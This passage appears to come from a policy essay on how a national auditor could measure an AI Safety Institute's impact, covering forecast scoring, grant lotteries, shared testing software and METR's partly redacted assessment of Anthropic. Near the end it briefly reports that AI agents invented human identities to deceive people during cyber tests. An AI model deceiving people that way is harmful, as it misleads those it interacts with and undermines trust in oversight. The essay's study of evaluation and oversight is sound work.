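The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If an official raised the probability from 20% to 60%, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.16 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.04 to 0.36 if it does not. A single question can't show whether the officials learned anything, but if their average over 40 questions falls from 0.24 to 0.18, they have probably learned something true. They might have learned some of it from newspapers, so a second group of officials would get only a summary of the news. If that group's average falls from 0.24 to 0.21, half of the first group's improvement is additional.

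Forecasts of a whole programme's effect are harder to check. Before parliament votes on a budget increase, forecasters could predict the number of serious incidents with and without the new money, but only one of the two predictions can be compared with what happens. The comparison between the predictions can also mislead. A government is more likely to raise the budget after a frightening incident, so a forecaster may reasonably predict more incidents if the budget rises, and the programme will seem to cause them. Forecasters should instead be asked what would happen if the same government, knowing the same facts, had made the other decision.

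An auditor could use a grant lottery to test the forecasters. For each of the 40 near-equal teams, the forecasters would estimate the chance that it will be working on its problem in two years, with a grant and without one. Suppose their estimates average 70% with a grant and 40% without, an effect of 30 points. If the actual rates turn out to be 60% and 45%, an effect of 15 points, the auditor has a reason to halve these forecasters' estimates of the effect of similar schemes that had no lottery.

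Written forecasts also protect against hindsight. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the evidence clearly moved against the forecast. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, was not surprised by METR's result and was surprised that others were. Without written forecasts, anyone can say afterwards that a result did not surprise them, and an auditor cannot tell whether a study told ministers anything new.

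### Testing software and standards

AISI publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The number of downloads is an output, so to judge the software's effect the auditor needs to know what its users did before. Suppose 200 organisations use such a tool, and 120 of them switched from another free one. Those 120 gained a little convenience. Another 50 had written their own software, so they saved the time their engineers spent maintaining it. The remaining 30 had not tested their models at all. They matter most, although some of them would have taken up another free tool within a year or two.

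This count leaves out one possible benefit of shared software. If 200 organisations test in the same way, they can compare results, even if each already had a good tool. The auditor could look for cases in which one organisation used another's results without repeating the tests.

Standards take longer to trace because companies rarely say where a rule came from. The auditor can compare dated versions of companies' safety policies and look for wording that appears soon after the institute published it. METR's list of common elements in companies' policies, updated in December 2025, would be a useful starting point. Matching wording is weak evidence if the companies helped to write the standard, as they often do. Direct evidence, such as an internal email crediting the standard, would be much stronger.

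### Reading what nobody can publish

Much of the evidence on testing is secret, so the auditor has to read it and publish a finding without revealing it. AI companies and outside evaluators have been experimenting with ways to do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it was doing this because it cannot publish everything about its safety work, since some of the information could help malicious people or has commercial value.

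The main result so far is METR's conclusion, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and the use of AI.

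Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other work, and that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

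These disclosures are a good model for an auditor because they show readers what they must take on trust. METR also had better terms than it did for an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, although it did not ask for any cuts.

The November assessment still leaves readers unsure how much the secret evidence mattered. METR's estimate from benchmark scores, which it could publish, is 1.9, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's overall judgement is about 2, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, a range almost as wide. An auditor could make this clearer by writing down one estimate from the public evidence and another after reading the secret files. Readers would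 have to take little on trust if the estimate moved from 1.9 to 2, but much more if it moved from 1.4 to 2.

Two auditors could also read the same files and record their conclusions separately before discussing them. Outsiders could not check the files, but they could see whether the auditors agreed.

An auditor can also report whether a public document fairly represents the private one without revealing secrets. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and added that the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe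 from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A national auditor could check AISI's public reports against its classified ones in the same way.

The auditor needs both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report, which Anthropic has provided at least since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on drafts with and without the redactions. The auditor should also mark each conclusion that rests on secret material, as METR tried to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

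Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should go further and publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this lets companies learn from one another, lets independent scientists take part, and lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. The last reason applies strongly to a public audit, because an institute and its ministry would both welcome a vague endorsement. Some of AISI's evidence must stay secret, but a company should not have the last word on evidence that is only commercially sensitive. The government could appoint a retired judge to settle disputes over what to publish.

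An audit office has a right to see AISI's files, but that right probably does not cover a company's own list of flaws, which is needed to count the additional flaws that AISI found. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should use its power to demand documents from Anthropic, including the full assessment. Legal powers would make auditors less dependent on companies' goodwill, but companies might then withdraw from AISI's voluntary tests. It seems better to make access a condition of the tests first, and to use legal powers only if a company refuses.

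### Gaming, cost and caution

People will produce more findings if they know an auditor will count them. Testers could report one flaw as five, or look for easy flaws because there are more of them. The company could backdate its own discoveries to make the institute look unnecessary. Sealed and dated lists deal with backdating, and the outside panel that matches the lists can merge the duplicates. The panel can also grade each flaw by the harm it could cause, and the auditor can report only the serious ones. Earlier work that *STAR* cites used rewards for finding flaws with a large impact, and an institute could do the same with its own testers. A ministry could still quote the total in a press release, so the audit report should leave it out.

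Such an assessment would cost little compared with the programme's budget. METR's took about 27 person-weeks, or 0.6 of a working year. At £200,000 per person per year, that is £120,000, or 0.13% of a £90 million annual budget. Ten such studies a year would cost a little over 1%. These figures exclude the time of the company's staff, which could be considerable. People with the right skills are also scarce, and METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for its own work. Most audit offices would have to hire outside experts, who should not own shares in the companies or be looking for jobs there.

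Holding secret evidence creates a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An audit office that holds lists of unfixed flaws would be a more attractive target than METR, so its staff should read the lists at the institute and take no copies. The auditor should also count the harm that testing causes. For example, AI agents invented human identities to deceive people during AISI's cyber tests, as Moody (2026) describes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*.

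The hardest objection to answer is that audits make researchers cautious. Grant-holders who expect their results to be counted in two years will find a modest study that is sure to work more attractive than an ambitious one. The auditor can reduce this pressure by judging a group of projects together and asking the funder to record in advance how many it expects to succeed. If the funder expects one in 20 to succeed, the chance that 20 such projects all fail is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, so even a complete failure would be weak evidence against the funder. The chance that 100 such projects all fail is only 0.6%, so if that happened, the auditor could reasonably doubt the funder's judgement. A funder that expects most projects to fail also needs to publish the failures, since other researchers can learn from them.

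METR's experience suggests that auditors should give little weight to an institute's surveys of its own staff, which an institute under audit may be tempted to use because they are cheap and do not threaten anyone. In its review of a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was small and the questions were too coarse.

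### An example

The following invented results are for an institute that has tested 20 models and held ten grant rounds in five years. The testing cost £150 million, and the 150 grants awarded by lottery cost £30 million. The numbers per model and per round match those in the examples above.

| Work | What the institute added | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 100 to 240 flaws fixed before release | Whether to count flaws that users would have reported within two months |
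| Grants awarded by lot | 8 to 38 teams still working on their problem after two years | Chance differences between winners and losers |
| Advice | A fall of 0.03 to 0.06 in officials' forecasting error | Whether officials would have read the news without the institute |
| Testing software | 10 to 30 organisations testing for the first time | How many would have found another free tool |
| Secret work | A 60% or 85% chance that it led to at least one serious fix | Which of two auditors is right about the same files |

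The first page of the audit report, which is all that many members of parliament will read, could say:

Companies fixed between 100 and 240 flaws before release that they would not have fixed by then without the institute's tests. Each fix cost the institute between £0.6 million and £1.5 million. The higher figure excludes flaws that users would soon have reported. The institute and the companies probably missed at least 300 more flaws in the areas that both tested, and the auditors have no estimate for areas that neither tested. Two auditors read the institute's secret files and disagreed about their importance. The companies withheld their own test records for four of the 20 models, so the auditors assumed that the companies had found the same share of flaws in those four as in the rest. If the companies had already found everything that the institute found in those four, the number of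 additional fixes falls to between 80 and 192.
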